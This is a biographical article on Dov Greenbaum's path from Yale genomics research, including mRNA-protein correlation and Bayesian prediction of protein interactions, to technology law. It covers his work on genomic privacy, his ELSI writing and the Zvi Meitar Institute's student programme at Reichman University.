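# Dov Greenbaum: a career from Yale genomics to technology law at Reichman University

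## Who is Dov Greenbaum, and what did he do as a scientist at Yale?

Dov Greenbaum is a law professor at Reichman University, a private university in Herzliya, Israel, where he directs the Zvi Meitar Institute for Legal Implications of Emerging Technologies. He started out as a biologist and finished a doctorate at Yale in 2004. He then took a law degree at the University of California, Berkeley, and practised patent law in California and Israel before moving to the institute. According to Reichman University's *Prof. Dov Greenbaum*, he also has a joint appointment at Yale as an adjunct professor, and he still publishes with the Yale bioinformatician Mark Gerstein, lately about AI.

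Genomics is the study of an organism's whole set of DNA, rather than of single genes. Studying thousands of genes at once produces more data than anyone can read by eye, so the field relies on bioinformatics, the use of computing and statistics to analyse biological data. ELSI, short for ethical, legal and social implications, is a research field that began with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, and has since extended to other technologies. Much of Greenbaum's later writing is ELSI work, but his two most cited papers are bioinformatics studies of baker's yeast.

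### Training and the Gerstein laboratory

Reichman University lists Yeshiva University first among the places where Greenbaum earned degrees or held postdoctoral positions, but gives no subject or year for it. His Yale doctorate is dated, but sources describe its field differently. *Dov Greenbaum, CIPP/E*, a biography from the privacy professionals' association IAPP that still uses Reichman's former name, IDC Herzliya, describes it as a PhD in genetics. Reichman's Hebrew biography gives the field as genetics and bioinformatics. Its English biography names no field and says only that the research "focused on informatics and big data".

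These are probably all descriptions of the same thing. On a paper of August 2003 his address is Yale's Department of Genetics. On another, seven weeks later, it is the Department of Molecular Biophysics and Biochemistry, which was Gerstein's department. That looks like a genetics student doing computational work in someone else's laboratory, and it would explain why his later Yale post is in Molecular Biophysics and Biochemistry and not in genetics. (The title of that post varies too: assistant professor in the older biography, adjunct professor in the newer one.)

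Gerstein's group does computational biology on a large scale. The Gerstein Lab's own list, *Main Scientific Publications*, included 767 papers in June 2026, on subjects such as gene annotation, psychiatric disorders and the design of drug molecules. Greenbaum's collaboration with Gerstein goes back to at least 2001, when they published a paper in *Genome Research* on how to relate different kinds of genomic data. Greenbaum was the first author and Gerstein the last. In the life sciences, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last usually runs the laboratory.

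*Dov Greenbaum* (2024), a page on the citation aggregator Exaly, lists 1,453 and 1,183 citations for the two 2003 papers as of early 2024, nearly half of the 5,611 for all his listed work. Aggregators make mistakes, but only a large one would change that share much.

### Can messenger RNA stand in for protein?

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), and then ribosomes read the mRNA and assemble the protein. Proteins do most of the cell's work, so biologists usually want to know how much of each protein a cell contains. In 2003, protein levels were harder to measure than mRNA levels. Microarrays, chips that carry probes for thousands of genes, could measure mRNA levels for most of a genome at once. The usual method for proteins, which spreads them across a gel by charge and size, detected only the abundant ones. In one yeast experiment, the average protein detected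 on the gel had 51,200 copies per cell, and none had fewer than 1,000.

So researchers measured mRNA and hoped that its levels tracked protein levels. In *Comparing protein abundance and mRNA expression levels on a genomic scale*, Greenbaum, Colangelo and colleagues (2003) examined how well they did. Greenbaum is the first of four authors and Gerstein the last, so the paper is about as close to Greenbaum's own as joint work gets. *Genome Biology* published it as an opinion article, and much of it is a survey of measuring techniques.

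Earlier findings on how closely protein levels follow mRNA levels had varied widely. A study of 19 human liver proteins found a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. One yeast study found that genes with similar mRNA levels could differ twentyfold in protein levels, while another found a correlation of 0.76.

The 2003 paper addressed the question with a larger dataset. The team took four published sets of yeast protein measurements, two from gels and two from a newer mass-spectrometry method. They fitted each set to common mRNA data, converted the results back into protein quantities and, where sets overlapped, kept the value from the one they ranked highest. The correlation between mRNA and protein levels was 0.66 across the 2,044 genes that had both measurements, which means that mRNA accounts for about 44% of the variation in protein in a linear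 fit. mRNA levels are therefore useful for studying broad patterns, but they don't predict the level of a particular protein well.

The figure of 0.66 may somewhat overstate the agreement, because Greenbaum and colleagues used the mRNA data to align the protein sets and then compared the protein sets with the same mRNA data. They acknowledge a different weakness, that the mass-spectrometry data were only semi-quantitative, but argue that merging made the data good enough to use.

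As for why the match is so loose, they give a simple equation for how the amount of a protein changes over time. Write $E_i$ for the mRNA level of gene $i$ and $P_i$ for the amount of its protein:

$$\frac{dP_i}{dt} = S\,E_i - D\,P_i$$

Here $S$ is the rate at which each mRNA yields protein and $D$ is the rate at which each protein breaks down. When the amount of protein is steady, the left side is zero and $P_i = (S/D)\,E_i$. If $S$ and $D$ were the same for every gene, protein would be proportional to mRNA and the correlation would be 1. In a real cell, ribosomes translate some mRNAs much faster than others, and some proteins last much longer. Noise in the mRNA and protein measurements weakens the correlation further.

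The team also compared how well mRNA levels correlated with protein levels in different groups of genes. The correlation was 0.89 for the genes whose mRNA levels varied most as the cell grows and divides, and the team reasoned that the cell must be controlling those proteins through their mRNA. It was 0.20 for the genes whose mRNA levels varied least, presumably because the cell sets those protein levels at a later stage. For the 100 genes whose mRNA ribosomes occupied most heavily, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.30 for the 100 they occupied least. It also differed by location, at 0.80 for proteins of the nucleolus, the part of the nucleus that makes ribosomes, and 0.42 for those of the mitochondria. This explanation of where the cell exerts control is plausible, but correlations like these can't establish it. They do show that mRNA was a decent proxy for protein levels in some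 groups of genes and close to worthless in others.

Later researchers have accepted the general finding but disagreed about the size of the gap. Li, Bickel and Biggin (2014), in *System wide analyses have underestimated protein abundances and the importance of transcription*, reanalysed surveys of mammalian cells in which mRNA explained only 10–40% of the differences in protein abundance, and found that errors in the protein data had made mRNA look less important than it is. *Workability of mRNA Sequencing for Predicting Protein Abundance*, a 2023 review, still describes mRNA levels alone as insufficient for predicting protein levels.

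### Predicting which proteins work together

The other 2003 paper, *A Bayesian Networks Approach for Predicting Protein-Protein Interactions from Genomic Data*, appeared in *Science* that October. In it, Jansen, Yu, Greenbaum and colleagues (2003) tried to work out which yeast proteins belong to the same complex, a group of proteins that act as a unit, using mRNA data as only one of several kinds of evidence. Greenbaum is third of ten authors, with Ronald Jansen first and Gerstein last, and several of the others were at the University of Toronto. The paper doesn't list individual contributions, so we can't tell what Greenbaum did or credit the method to him.

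Interacting protein pairs are hard to identify because they are rare. Yeast has about 6,000 proteins and therefore about 18 million possible pairs, of which perhaps 100,000 at most interact. When true cases are that rare, even a good test produces far more false positives than true ones. The paper compares this to a medical test with a 1% false-positive rate for a disease that one person in a thousand has, where about ten healthy people test positive for every sick one. The laboratory screens of the day were far from accurate enough to overcome this problem. *Weak Indicators and Communities* (2014), a set of Saarland University lecture slides on the paper, puts the errors in one common type of screen at up to 50%.

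The team's answer was to pool many weak clues using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. In terms of odds it reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds, before any evidence, that a random pair belongs to the same complex. The likelihood ratio is the share of true pairs that show a given clue, divided by the share of false pairs that show it. If the clues are independent, so that one tells you nothing about another once you know whether the pair is a true one, their ratios simply multiply:

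$$L(f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n) = L(f_1) \times L(f_2) \times \cdots \times L(f_n)$$

To calculate the ratios, the team needed pairs already classed as true or false. They took 8,250 true pairs from a catalogue of complexes that curators had compiled by hand from the literature. For false pairs, they used about 2.7 million whose proteins sit in different compartments of the cell, assuming that proteins that never come into contact don't work together. The clues were whether the two proteins' mRNA levels rise and fall together, whether the proteins have similar biological functions (from two separate catalogues), and whether the cell can survive without them.

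The survival clue is an example of how to calculate a likelihood ratio. According to Saarland University's slides, both proteins were essential to the cell in 1,114 of 2,150 true pairs (51.8%) and in 81,924 of 573,724 false pairs (14.3%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3.6, which is real evidence but weak on its own.

The prior odds of 1 in 600 came from an estimate that 30,000 of the 18 million pairs were real, which the slides describe as "mostly an educated guess". A pair therefore needs a combined likelihood ratio above 600 to be more likely real than not, and the team used 600 as its cutoff.

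In this example, only the 3.6 and the prior odds are real. If two proteins are both essential (ratio 3.6), their mRNA levels rise and fall closely together (say 20) and their functions are very similar (say 25), the combined ratio is 3.6 × 20 × 25 = 1,800. Multiplying that by prior odds of 1/600 gives posterior odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the pair shares a complex. Without the evidence from function, the ratio falls to 72, the odds to 0.12 and the chance to about 11%.

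Multiplying is only safe if the clues are independent. If someone counted the mRNA clue in this example twice, as though two experiments had found it separately, the odds would jump from 3:1 to 60:1 with no new information. Gerstein Lab's *Networks* (2026), a summary of a lecture on the method, warns about this double counting. The 2003 team multiplied ratios for the genomic clues, which they took to be essentially uncorrelated. They used a "fully connected" network, which gives each combination of results its own ratio, to combine four existing laboratory screens that clearly overlapped.

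At the cutoff of 600, the genomic clues yielded 9,897 predicted pairs and recovered about 27% of the known true ones. The four laboratory screens together yielded 163 pairs and recovered less than 1%. No single clue or screen was enough to pass the cutoff. With a looser cutoff, at which there were about three true pairs for every ten false ones, the genomic clues recovered 75% and the screens 21%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the screens, as the paper acknowledges, because they had covered only parts of the genome and may have been detecting different kinds of interaction from those in the catalogue.

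The 27% also calls for some caution. Biologists often infer a protein's function from the proteins it interacts with, so a catalogue of functions may already include some of the information in a catalogue of complexes. New experiments are a better test, and the team ran them on 98 proteins. They attached a chemical tag to each protein, used the tag to pull it out of the cell, and identified what came with it. The experiments found 424 interactions that the method had also predicted at a cutoff of 300. Of these, 185 were already listed as true pairs, 16 were listed as supposedly false ones, and 223 were on neither list. One of the 223 was between Tef2 and Eft2, two proteins that help ribosomes lengthen a growing protein chain. Nobody had demonstrated an interaction between the two factors they belong to. The 424 includes only successes, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it is evidence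 that the method could find interactions outside its training data.

Adding more clues, the obvious next step, didn't help much. *Assessing the limits of genomic data integration for predicting protein networks* (2005), a follow-up from Yale, considered 16 clues and found seven with enough data to use. Using seven clues instead of the original four raised the share of true pairs recovered by at most three percentage points at any given rate of false alarms. The gain was small because there were few strong clues, not because of double counting, since the clues were very nearly independent.

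Progress came from using the three-dimensional shapes of proteins as evidence. PrePPI, a 2012 method that combined this structural evidence with the kinds of clues used in 2003, predicted about 30,000 high-confidence interactions for yeast and 300,000 for humans. The *Science* paper is now mainly of historical and teaching interest, and it was still on the suggested reading list for the Gerstein Lab's lecture in March 2026.

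## How did he move from genomics into law?

Greenbaum began publishing on law before he had finished his doctorate, and the subject came out of his laboratory work. His study of mRNA and protein in yeast relied on merging data that other groups had collected, and bioinformatics in general depends on databases that others own. Greenbaum and Gerstein (2003) treated this as a legal problem in *A universal legal framework as a prerequisite for database interoperability*, a four-page article in *Nature Biotechnology*. As the title indicates, their thesis was that separate databases need a common legal framework before they can work together.

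He made the case at greater length the same year in "Are We Legislating Away Our Scientific Future?", an article he wrote alone for the *Duke Law & Technology Review*. A footnote describes him as a sixth-year genetics student in Gerstein's laboratory with a 1998 bachelor's degree in biology and economics from Yeshiva University, so he went more or less straight from college to Yale.

### The database problem

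The legal uncertainty he described goes back to *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, a 1991 US Supreme Court decision. Before it, courts had let database owners claim copyright because compiling the data had taken hard work, an argument known as "sweat of the brow". In *Feist*, the Court held that copyright in a collection of facts covers only the original part, usually the arrangement, and that anyone may copy the facts. A scientific database is nearly all facts, so its owner has little copyright protection.

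Greenbaum argued that this had hurt scientists, even though it seemed to favour them. Owners who couldn't count on copyright wrote long, restrictive licences and put technical locks on their data. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act then made it illegal to get around the locks, in some cases even for uses that copyright law permits. Universities, equally unsure of their rights, negotiated at length. A licence could cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which research funders were reluctant to pay. Many owners kept their data as trade secrets instead.

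His example was protein measurement, which is slow and expensive. Academic laboratories had little of this data, while large drug companies had databases full of it that they didn't share. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of what researchers at several companies told him. He added that most of the companies' lawyers wouldn't talk about it.

A 1996 European Union directive had already strengthened protection by giving database owners a separate fifteen-year right to stop others from extracting significant portions of the data. Each update restarted the fifteen years, so in practice the right could last indefinitely. The US Congress was considering its own law, under heavy lobbying from the commercial database industry. Greenbaum thought most of the proposals would harm research and doubted they would even lead to more databases.

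Greenbaum instead proposed letting owners sell access at market prices for an embargo period so they could recover their costs. The law would then make them license the data to academics on standard terms, an arrangement known as compulsory licensing. Owners would have some legal protection during and after the embargo. In return, they would limit their technical locks and follow common standards so that researchers could link databases.

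This is a reasonable bargain for databases that are already on sale, but it's less clear that it would attract the drug companies in his example. A company that keeps its data secret has no reason to accept the bargain unless it values the new protection more than the secrecy.

### Law school, patents and fellowships

After Yale, Greenbaum earned a JD, the standard American law degree, at Berkeley. A biography for a continuing legal education course says his law studies focused on emerging technologies and intellectual property. His published biographies don't date the degree, but an author's note in *PLoS Computational Biology* listed it by December 2011. He was already writing for law journals before then, including an 85-page article in a Vanderbilt law journal in 2008, which he later cited on how films affect the public's understanding of science.

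By the end of 2011 he was also licensed to practise in California and before the US Patent and Trademark Office. The Patent Office requires practitioners to have scientific or technical training, so his genetics doctorate was useful there. He has since earned the CIPP/E, a credential in European data protection law from the privacy association IAPP.

Greenbaum has worked in both patent litigation, which is fighting over patents in court, and patent prosecution, which is drafting applications and arguing for them before a patent office. His speaker biography for Cyber Week, a conference in Tel Aviv, says that he litigated in Silicon Valley and prosecuted patents in Israel. Reichman University's *Program Staff and Leadership* describes the litigation as biopharmaceutical and lists robotics, software, computer hardware and defence among the fields in which he drafted patents. Most of that drafting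 had little to do with genetics, which may help to explain the range of technologies he later wrote about.

The 2011 *PLoS* paper lists Sanford T. Colb & Co., an intellectual property firm in Rehovot, Israel, among its addresses. The address is almost certainly Greenbaum's, since he was the only lawyer among the four authors. According to Reichman University's Hebrew biography, he also worked as a patent attorney at the Reinhold Cohn group, another Israeli firm, until he became head of the Zvi Meitar Institute, which opened in November 2014. The sources don't give the year he joined either firm.

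He also held two postdoctoral fellowships, again undated. The Branco Weiss Fellowship, hosted by ETH Zurich, is for scientists and engineers who want to bring social and cultural questions into their work. According to the Max Planck Institute of Molecular Plant Physiology's *Conserving our natural world through synthetic genomes*, the Swiss entrepreneur Branco Weiss founded it in 2002, and candidates need a PhD. If that rule applied when he was a fellow, he can't have held it before 2004. The other fellowship was at Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, which studies biotech discoveries and how the law shapes their effects, according to Stanford Law School's *Center for Law and the Biosciences*. The 2011 paper also lists addresses at Stanford and at a health law and bioethics centre at Ono Academic College in Israel, so he was apparently doing patent work and academic bioethics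 at the same time.

### Why is a genome hard to keep private?

Genomic privacy means protecting people from being identified, or having facts about them revealed, through their genetic data. *Genomics and Privacy* (Greenbaum, Sboner and colleagues, 2011), again with Gerstein as last author, returned to the question of who may use biological data. In 2003 the main obstacle had been intellectual property. In 2011 the team still mentioned it, but they expected privacy, along with the growing size of the data, to close off many of the open databases that bioinformatics had relied on as it developed.

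Removing the names from a set of genomes doesn't make it anonymous, because the DNA is itself an identifier. People differ at millions of single letters of DNA, called SNPs. Greenbaum and colleagues wrote that 75 independent SNPs, "if not fewer", are enough to identify one person.

A rough calculation shows why so few are enough. Suppose that a SNP comes in two equally common versions, A and B. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, so a quarter of people are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB. The chance that two unrelated people match at that SNP is

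$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^2 = \tfrac38$$

and the chance that they match at all 75 is $(3/8)^{75}$, or about 1 in $10^{32}$. Real SNPs are usually less evenly split and therefore less informative, but there is plenty of room to spare. With ideal ones, 24 would bring the expected number of chance matches among eight billion people below one.

To put a name to a genome, someone also needs a second sample to compare it with. The team wrote that this could come from a discarded personal item, a medical sample, a police database or a close relative. Even pooling many people's DNA does not fully protect them. A 2008 study had shown that an analyst who knows a person's SNPs can work out whether that person's DNA is in a mixture. Each contributor shifts the pool very slightly towards their own DNA, and these shifts add up over many thousands of SNPs.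 In response, the US National Institutes of Health, the Broad Institute and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to data from studies linking genes to disease.

Hiding the sensitive parts of a genome is not reliable either. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published his genome but withheld his version of the *APOE* gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium, so researchers can use the DNA on either side of a gap to predict what is missing. They showed that Watson's gap was too small to hide his variant.

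The team also distinguished identification from characterisation, which is what a genome reveals about a person who has been identified. Volunteers may agree to be named without realising how much their DNA will reveal when scientists can read it better. They can't withdraw it after publication, and each of their children carries half of it. I think this is the paper's strongest argument, because better anonymisation wouldn't solve the problem.

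### What did the 2011 paper propose?

The size of sequencing data made all of this harder. A hospital can encrypt a short medical record and decrypt it when a doctor needs to read it, but sequencing data ran to terabytes, and calculating with that much encrypted data was cumbersome. Many laboratories couldn't even download the data easily.

Small laboratories also lacked staff to secure the computers and fill in the forms. Access to a controlled database often required approval from an ethics board, which could take months, and a new kind of analysis might require a second approval. More than 34,000 investigators had viewed the first genome from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers agree to publication, while the International Cancer Genome Consortium had approved seven projects for its controlled data in about ten months. Greenbaum and colleagues called the difference striking,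 but it exaggerates how much the controls hindered research, because it compares views of a web page with approved research projects.

The technical remedies mostly involved releasing less. A database could publish only the variants near a gene of interest, averages over stretches of the genome, or artificial genomes made by shuffling variants among the members of a group. The authors conceded that none of these fully hides the participants.

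They were more hopeful about experiments that measure gene activity. These experiments now produce sequences, which contain the participants' variants, but researchers often need only the activity levels. A file format from Gerstein's group stored the activity levels separately from the sequences, so that a database could publish the levels and restrict access to the sequences. Some risk remained, because a pattern of activity might itself identify a person.

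On the legal side, the most radical option was to promise no privacy and recruit only volunteers who accepted that. The authors called this "ethically honest" but doubted that it would work for millions of people. Another option was to license researchers much as states license lawyers. Researchers would have to show that they could handle private data, and would face penalties or lose access if they misused it. Greenbaum presumably contributed to that comparison. The authors acknowledged its limits: academics, unlike bankers and lawyers, have a reason to publish data, and many of the people handling genomes are students.

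The remaining proposal was a government-supported cloud. Researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and the system would log every access. The difficulty of moving such large files would become an advantage, and small laboratories would get the same security as large ones. I find this the most convincing of the proposals, but logs only help if someone reads them. The proposal also lacks a check on the results that leave the cloud, which is needed if summaries can expose participants, as the team's own discussion of pooled DNA suggests.

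Some of these ideas have since become research projects in Gerstein's laboratory. Its publication list includes a 2020 paper on using a blockchain to log access to genome datasets, and a 2026 paper on calculating genetic risk scores with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Greenbaum is not an author of either, but he co-wrote a 2022 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* with Can Kockan, Donghoon Lee and Gerstein. Its title calls for "the Convergence of Legal and Technical Solutions", in line with his 2011 position that neither kind of remedy is enough alone.

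The same year, Greenbaum and Gerstein (2022) turned to criminal law in *Genomic research data and the justice system*, a two-page article for *Science*. Genetic data cross easily between research, health care, commerce and law enforcement, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts. The Center also notes that the Department of Justice has funded prosecutors to look for leads through genealogical searches. Beyond policing, the Petrie-Flom Center's *Research Misconduct* (2026), a comment from Harvard Law School prompted by newspaper reporting on a large study of children, warns that people can exploit research data for purposes that the volunteers never agreed to.

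### What did he want to change about ELSI?

Privacy is one of the oldest subjects in research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). In *Expanding ELSI to all areas of innovative science and technology* (2015), Greenbaum recalls that he had to take an ELSI class as a graduate student and didn't see the point of it.

Some of that scepticism remains in *Grand challenge* (Greenbaum, 2013), the opening statement for a new ELSI section of *Frontiers in Genetics*. Frontiers lists him as the section's specialty chief editor. ELSI began in 1988, when Watson, newly in charge of the US genome programme, changed a speech at the last minute and set aside money for it. The share was 3% at first and later 3% to 5% a year, totalling hundreds of millions of dollars. Greenbaum acknowledged the complaint that this money had paid for a "large standing army of academic ethicists", and that many of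 them were ignorant of how industry works and bound to find something to fight about.

His answer was to reform the field. He wanted ELSI researchers to involve the public and to work faster, using social media among other things. He also wanted them to be more international, as the science already was, and to look beyond genomics to neuroscience, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

His sharpest criticism was that ELSI work was often funded as a small part of a larger scientific grant, so the people studying a project's ethics depended on colleagues who wanted the project to go ahead. Some of these researchers had described subtle pressure to reach favorable conclusions. Greenbaum called for more grants devoted mainly to ELSI or led by ELSI researchers.

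Greenbaum was less clear about what should happen when ELSI researchers find a serious problem. He wrote that social concerns may guide science but should "rarely be used to limit science", and that research might sometimes have to go ahead even when most people disapprove. He also wanted ELSI to set red lines for science. These positions are compatible only if there is a way to identify the rare cases in which science should be limited, and he left that for the field to work out.

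The 2015 article, in *Nature Biotechnology*, extended the argument to all of science and technology and introduced the Zvi Meitar Institute as a place to put it into practice. He reported further criticisms that generous ELSI funding had encouraged speculation about unlikely events and that some bioethicists filled gaps in their scientific knowledge with fiction. He replied that the field had kept growing and that governments kept appointing bioethics commissions, which shows demand for this kind of work but not whether it is good.

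Ignacio Macpherson and Ignacio Segarra (2017), at two universities in Barcelona, addressed the missing test in *Grand challenge*, a commentary on the 2013 article. They accepted his reforms, which they said were already taking shape, but argued that the words "ethical", "legal" and "social" were themselves still a problem. Their main example was human enhancement. In their view, most people would say that nobody can be forced to become better, but find it hard to explain why, because they have no settled idea of what perfection or autonomy is. Faster communication wouldn't help much if the public can't grasp what is at stake.

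This is a good objection. A committee can't draw a red line without some view of what it is protecting. But Macpherson and Segarra don't offer one, and their commentary ends with a series of questions about what is good for a human being.

### From implications to institutions

Greenbaum's later work is more practical. In the July editorial *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, Greenbaum (2026) introduces a collection of papers and argues that ELSI is changing from a study of implications into "a practice of infrastructure-building". The infrastructure is the rules and institutions through which a society governs genetic technology. He calls the main challenge ethical scalability, by which he means keeping them legitimate as genomics goes from exceptional to routine.

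One of his examples is the reclassification of genetic variants. A laboratory may tell a patient that a variant is harmless, and years later new evidence may link it to disease. A consent form signed on the day of the test doesn't settle who should watch for that evidence or contact the patient. One paper in the collection proposes dividing these duties among laboratories, clinicians, patients and health systems. Somebody also has to keep the records and pay for the follow-up.

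Another example is 23andMe, which sold genetic tests directly to the public. In December 2024 Greenbaum and Gerstein published an opinion piece in *The Hill* urging the company to secure its DNA databases. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, potentially exposing the data of millions of customers whose main protection was a corporate privacy policy. Greenbaum connects the case to a proposal by contributors writing about China. They suggest replacing ownership of such data with custodianship, in which a trustee has a duty to protect the data and share them responsibly.

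The collection is also some evidence that his earlier reforms have made progress. It includes work on Japan, South Korea, China, Portugal and the Gulf states, and covers synthetic biology and brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown in the laboratory. One survey of nearly 5,000 American adults found that accepting evolution predicted support for genomic medicine better than political affiliation did. But these papers all come from the section he edits, so they can't show how far the field as a whole has moved. He points out that many of them don't engage with one another, and that the Japanese studies barely discuss the Korean or Chinese ones.

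His position on independence has shifted the most. In 2013 he worried that ELSI researchers were too beholden to the scientists they worked with. In 2026 he broadly favours embedding them in research communities, where they can influence a technology while its designers are still making choices. He concedes that this closeness "can blunt the critical distance" that makes their work valuable, and that rules written inside a research programme may leave its assumptions unchallenged. The separate grants he asked for in 2013 would help with that, but he doesn't return to them in the editorial.

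## What does he do at Reichman University and its Zvi Meitar Institute?

Greenbaum is a professor of law at Reichman University's Harry Radzyner Law School and directs the school's Zvi Meitar Institute (ZMI). Students at the institute spend a year on the legal and ethical problems of a technology, often with help from a company or government ministry that has a stake in it.

Much of his teaching is in this student programme, which he created. According to the Zvi Meitar Institute's booklet *Emerging Technologies Program 2024-2025*, he taught both of its courses that year, ran a workshop with guest speakers and directed the research projects. One course is an introduction to ELSI that also covers psychology and entrepreneurship. The other covers the law and business of sustainable technologies. Five years earlier, the second course was a general survey of technology law, from robotics and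 genetics to drones and space. In 2017 he published an article on using *Silicon Valley*, an HBO comedy about a start-up, to teach intellectual property law.

His title at Yale is less clear because sources differ. He is an "assistant professor" in the IAPP biography, which predates Reichman University's change of name in 2021, and an "adjunct professor" on Reichman's faculty page, which is undated but lists no publications after 2017. He is a "researcher" in the institute's booklets from 2019–20 to 2024–25. His publisher listed him as an "affiliate researcher" in 2023, and he is an "associate researcher" in his undated speaker biography for Cyber Week.

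These titles most likely come from different people describing his secondary research affiliation in different ways, and they don't look like a series of promotions. An assistant professor at an American university normally has a full-time junior post, which would be hard to combine with running an institute in Israel.

### Who was Zvi Meitar?

The university founded the institute in October 2014 with money from the Zvi and Ofra Meitar Family Fund, and the institute opened a month later. Sharon Rabin-Margalioth, an employment law scholar who was then dean of the law school, did much to establish it.

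Zvi Meitar (1933–2015) was a lawyer from Tel Aviv. He earned a master's degree in law at the Hebrew University in 1957 and started his own firm in 1962. It became one of Israel's largest and still bears his name, although he left it when he moved to London in 2001. He was president of Tel Aviv's law society from 1983 to 1995, and during that time sat on the state committee that appoints Israel's judges. From the 1970s he also had international business interests, including a partnership in a telecommunications group known for its Yellow Pages directories. He set up the family fund in 2004 to support education and culture, and died nine months after the institute was founded.

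Besides research and teaching, the institute aims to raise public awareness of how new technologies may affect society and to advise on policy. It favors innovation. Its website gives its goal as change that "promotes judicious innovation", and Uriel Reichman, the university's founder, describes its mission as protecting "liberty of the individual and incentives for further creation". Incentives to create are the usual justification for patents and copyright, so protecting them is a natural aim for an institute funded by a commercial lawyer and run by a patent attorney. It also fits Greenbaum's view in 2013 that social concerns should rarely limit science.

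Students have proposed strict rules despite this preference. One team in the class of 2020 studied AI systems that score people for jobs, schooling or health care, and recommended a regulator to supervise and certify these systems.

### How does the student programme work?

The Zvi Meitar Institute's program on emerging technologies admits about 15 students a year. They can come from any of the university's schools, mostly in their final year, and need an average of at least 85 but no legal or technical background. The institute's call for applicants, *Emerging Technologies Program 2026-2027* (2026), sets out three rounds of selection. Candidates send in an application, then attend an interview where they give a short talk about an emerging technology and the problems it raises, and finally spend a full day on group exercises.

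The programme is in English and carries 13 credits: four for the two courses, three for the workshop and six for the research project. Outside speakers come to the workshop every two weeks, and its credits count towards a student's average but not towards the degree. For the project, students form small teams, choose a problem in high tech, biotech or green tech, and work on it for five to seven hours a week outside class, with guidance from faculty and outside mentors. Each team is supposed to produce something a ministry, start-up or multinational can use. Students also learn to make podcasts and infographics, and they present their projects on stage at a closing event in June.

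The project earned four credits out of ten in 2019–20. By 2024–25 it earned six, two of them for a white paper, a policy document written for the organisations concerned. The 2026–27 call assigns all six credits to the project and a TED-style talk, with no separate credit for a white paper. Students still write up their research, but the talk is now a bigger part of the programme, even though a written document is more useful to a ministry.

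The Zvi Meitar Institute's *Zvi Meitar Emerging Technologies Program*, its booklet for 2019–20, counted 81 alumni. At about 15 a year, the total is probably between 170 and 190 by now. That booklet and four later ones summarise 26 projects:

| Class | Projects |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Technology for people with dementia; DNA data on a blockchain; algorithms in legal decisions; drone delivery; AI in medicine; authorship of works made with AI |
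| 2020 | Space debris; AI that ranks people; delivery by truck and drone; medical cannabis; smart speakers on campus |
| 2021 | Gene editing in poultry; detecting suicide risk on social media; virtual reality for charities; bacteria that detect landmines; games in schools |
| 2022 | Facial recognition of children; law as computer code; digital twins in health care; the fashion industry; uploading the mind |
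| 2024 | Geoengineering; anti-satellite activities; prisoners' DNA in medical research; AI in open-source intelligence; anti-ageing technology |

Half of the 2019 projects were about AI or algorithms, but since then only one or two out of five have been. The clearer change is that environmental topics have appeared, with projects on fashion in 2022 and geoengineering in 2024, which fits the new course on sustainable technologies.

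The early projects were also more closely tied to particular organisations. The class of 2019 worked with DNAtix, a company combining genetics and blockchain, and with Zipline, which delivers blood by drone. A year later, the truck-and-drone team worked with Gadfin, another drone company. The later summaries mostly don't name a partner, and it's hard to think of a client for a study of uploading the mind. Without a client, students are freer to criticise, but it's less likely that anyone will use their work.

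Some teams gathered their own data. For the poultry project, four students in the class of 2021 surveyed 400 people across Israel about using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on farms, where it could spare billions of chicks from suffering each year. According to the Zvi Meitar Institute's booklet, the students concluded that farms couldn't use CRISPR widely until somebody dealt with the public's fear of it. They proposed rules on labelling the quality and safety of modified livestock, and a committee to promote the technology. The project shows the institute's preference for innovation most clearly, because the students treated public fear mainly as an obstacle.

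The 2024 project on prisoners is the closest to Greenbaum's own work on genomic privacy. Genetic medicine works less well for groups that researchers have seldom studied. Prisoners often come from such groups, so the three students argued for collecting prisoners' DNA, with safeguards for privacy and consent. The aim is fair, but consent is hard to trust in a prison, where refusing may seem risky. Another danger is that police or prosecutors will want the data. Greenbaum and Gerstein had written about research DNA and the justice system two years earlier.

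### Publishing with students

Some of the students' work has reached academic journals, including two law review articles from 2017. Sharon Nakar and Greenbaum wrote "Now You See Me. Now You Still Do", on facial recognition and the loss of privacy, for a Boston University journal of science and technology law. Amit Bar Sela, Uri Gafni and Ariela Lazan wrote "Sports is Fleeting, But Genetics is Forever" with him, on genetics in American college sport, for a Virginia sports law journal. The second title applies a point from his 2011 privacy paper to athletes, whose genomes stay informative for life and beyond, long after their few years of college sport. Another article that year reported an experiment with AI in legal practice.

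Reichman's faculty page lists eight of his articles from 2017, and his name comes last on six of them, after one to four co-authors. Law articles often have a single author, and legal scholars have no firm custom about who goes last. Greenbaum seems to have kept the custom in Gerstein's laboratory of listing the head last, and to run the institute a little like a laboratory, with students doing much of the research under his direction.

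He was still publishing this way in 2025. Reichman University's (2025) list of that year's faculty publications includes an article on carbon trading and another on digital copies of people, each with three co-authors named before Greenbaum. The list doesn't identify the co-authors as students.

### How much of the plan has the institute carried out?

According to its website, the Zvi Meitar Institute plans to write short policy summaries for governments, charities and companies, and to draft statutes and amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders submit to help a court decide a case. It also plans scholarly books and papers, grants, postdoctoral posts, public events and opinion columns.

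CTech, an Israeli technology news site, lists 20 columns by Greenbaum from between January 2021 and January 2023. Four are about space, three are about the metaverse, and others cover subjects such as bitcoin, IVF, esports and AI in hiring. While the class of 2022 was working on its projects, he published columns on law as computer code, digital fashion and digital twins, all close to subjects that its teams were studying. The institute has also had at least one postdoctoral researcher, Yuval Dorfan, an engineer who founded the university's synthetic biology unit.

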